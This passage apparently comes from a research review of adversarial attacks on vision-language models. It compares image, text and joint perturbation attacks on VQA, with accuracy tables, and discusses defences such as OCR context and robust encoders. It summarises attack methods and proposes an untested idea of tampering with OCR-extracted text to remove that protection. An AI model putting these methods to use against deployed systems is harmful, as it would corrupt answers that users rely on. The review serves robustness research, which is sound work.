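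They offer two explanations. One is that the attack harms only what it targets. In one example, they altered a picture of two sheep so that it matched the text "a photo of a sheep" less closely. LLaVA then gave completely wrong answers about the animals but could still answer questions about other things in the picture. The other explanation is that text in the prompt helps the model recover. LLaVA answered a question about the sheep correctly once the prompt included more context. Adding questions about whether particular objects were present also made image classification more robust.

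The first explanation is partly a criticism of the attack, because Cui and colleagues targeted the main object or a caption without using the VQA question. A different loss might have done more damage. Later attacks such as QAVA and VEAttack also don't use the question, but they disrupt visual features more broadly and lower VQA scores substantially. Context may help less on ScienceQA than the second explanation implies, because a model can presumably answer some of the questions without the image.

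*The Power of Decaying Steps* provides a cleaner test because it uses the same dataset, TextVQA, with two prompts: one with only the question, and one that adds the text that optical character recognition (OCR) extracted from the image. The table shows percent accuracy before and after the paper's strongest image attack.

| Model | Prompt | Before | After | Share lost (%) |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
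| LLaVA-1.5 | Question only | 47.3 | 20.9 | 56 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | Question and OCR text | 58.5 | 35.4 | 39 |
| PrismVLM | Question only | 56.9 | 22.8 | 60 |
| PrismVLM | Question and OCR text | 61.9 | 27.0 | 56 |

The extra text protects LLaVA considerably and PrismVLM only a little. It raises LLaVA's accuracy by 11 points on clean images and 14.5 under attack, so the model seems to rely on the text more when the image is unreliable. It raises PrismVLM's accuracy by 5 points on clean images and 4 under attack. The paper does not state whether the OCR program read the clean image or the altered one. If it read the clean one, the protection would be larger than in a real system, where only the altered image is available.

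A joint attack could be most useful on chat-style models when the prompt includes text from an OCR program. One of the TextVQA questions asks which company made a measuring cup, and the image attack changes PrismVLM's answer from "Pyrex" to "Precision". If the prompt also contained the word "Pyrex" from an OCR program, the model might resist the attack. A joint attacker who changed that word would remove the protection, and a person looking at the original cup would still answer "Pyrex". But none of the joint attacks above tests this kind of change, which differs from replacing a word in the question and requires control over text that the system normally generates itself.

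### Newer image attacks and defences

Much of the recent work on closed models tries to improve the image attack alone. In *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) build on M-Attack, an earlier method that makes small crops of the altered image resemble crops of a chosen target image according to surrogate models. They found that the gradients from successive crops were nearly at right angles, so the updates did little to reinforce each other. They attribute part of the problem to vision transformers, whose gradients change sharply when the image shifts slightly.

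*V-Attack* (2025) instead alters the "value" features inside the attention layers of an image encoder, and reports that this remains highly effective against leading commercial models. It beat an attack that targeted ordinary patch features but was otherwise identical, including the surrogate ensemble and image augmentation. *Grounding-Driven Attack* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) also aims to make attacks on an image encoder transfer better to large vision-language models. These methods would be stronger baselines for MMAS than PGD and CroPA, which transferred poorly to all three commercial models.

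Defences may also change the comparison. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) builds chat-style models around vision encoders trained to resist adversarial images. Training the whole model with such an encoder gave 11.7% higher VQA accuracy under strong image attacks than more limited ways of adding the encoder. Adversarial pre-training on large amounts of paired images and text mattered most, more than the scale of image-only training.

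Such a defence protects the image but has no obvious effect on how the language model handles a reworded question. An attacker would then have more reason to change the text, either alone or together with the image. The VLATTACK experiments are consistent with this, since the later stages added more to the attack's success on UniTAB when the image attack was weaker. Running a joint attack on a model before and after its image encoder is replaced with a robust one would test the idea directly.

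### Which models have faced all three attacks

Most of the literature is about image attacks. Jain and colleagues tabulated 65 works on attacks and vulnerabilities in multimodal language models. Of these, 58 involve images or video and 7 use only non-visual inputs. Some of the 65 cover attempts to elicit forbidden content or corrupt training data, so fewer are about causing wrong answers.

Some researchers still develop joint attacks mainly on older models. *HQA-VLAttack* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026), for example, changes one word of a caption and then the image, and tests the result on retrieval, grounding and captioning against models such as ALBEF, TCL and CLIP. The attack chooses substitutes from word vectors designed to keep synonyms close and antonyms apart, which should avoid some of the reversals of meaning that BERT's substitutes cause. But it also pulls the image toward captions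 of other pictures, which have no direct equivalent in VQA questions. Xu, Zhou and Zhou (2026) do address VQA in *ETV-Attack*, with what they call text-driven, visual-variable attacks.

The next table lists the attacks tested in individual experiments on newer or chat-style models. The information on commercial models in the last row comes from Promptfoo's *Progressive Attention LVLM Attack*, an entry in the software company's database that summarises a February 2026 paper on attacking selected regions of an image.

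| Models | Image only | Text only | Both | Task and limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaliGemma, BEiT-3 | yes | yes | yes | VQA, visible edits, 1,000 queries per example (Duan and colleagues) |
| LLaVA | yes | yes | yes | Target reply "I am sorry", 8/255 or 16/255, vector limit of 0.5 (Fang and colleagues) |
| Qwen3-VL and three other recent models | yes | yes | yes | Locating objects, total severity capped at 1 (Weissl and colleagues) |
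| Gemini 2.0, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | yes | no | yes | Target reply, attacks transferred from LLaVA (Fang and colleagues) |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview, GPT-5 Mini, Grok 4 Fast | yes | no | no | Attack on image regions (Promptfoo) |

None of these experiments tests all three attacks on VQA with a 2026 model. Weissl and colleagues came closest, with recent models and a shared budget, but they used a different task. Duan and colleagues used VQA, but with PaliGemma, from 2024, and BEiT-3, from 2022. The commercial models in the last row are more recent, but their developers have since released newer ones, and the row lists only an image attack.

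Closed models are hard to test partly because of the number of queries an attack can need. MMAS used 70,000 to build its universal changes, which is feasible on a local copy of LLaVA but expensive and conspicuous on a commercial service. But the Promptfoo entry also lists the open models Qwen3-VL, Gemma 3 and Llama 4 Maverick. Anyone can download their weights, so a researcher could run image-only, text-only and joint attacks on them with full access, using the same VQA questions.
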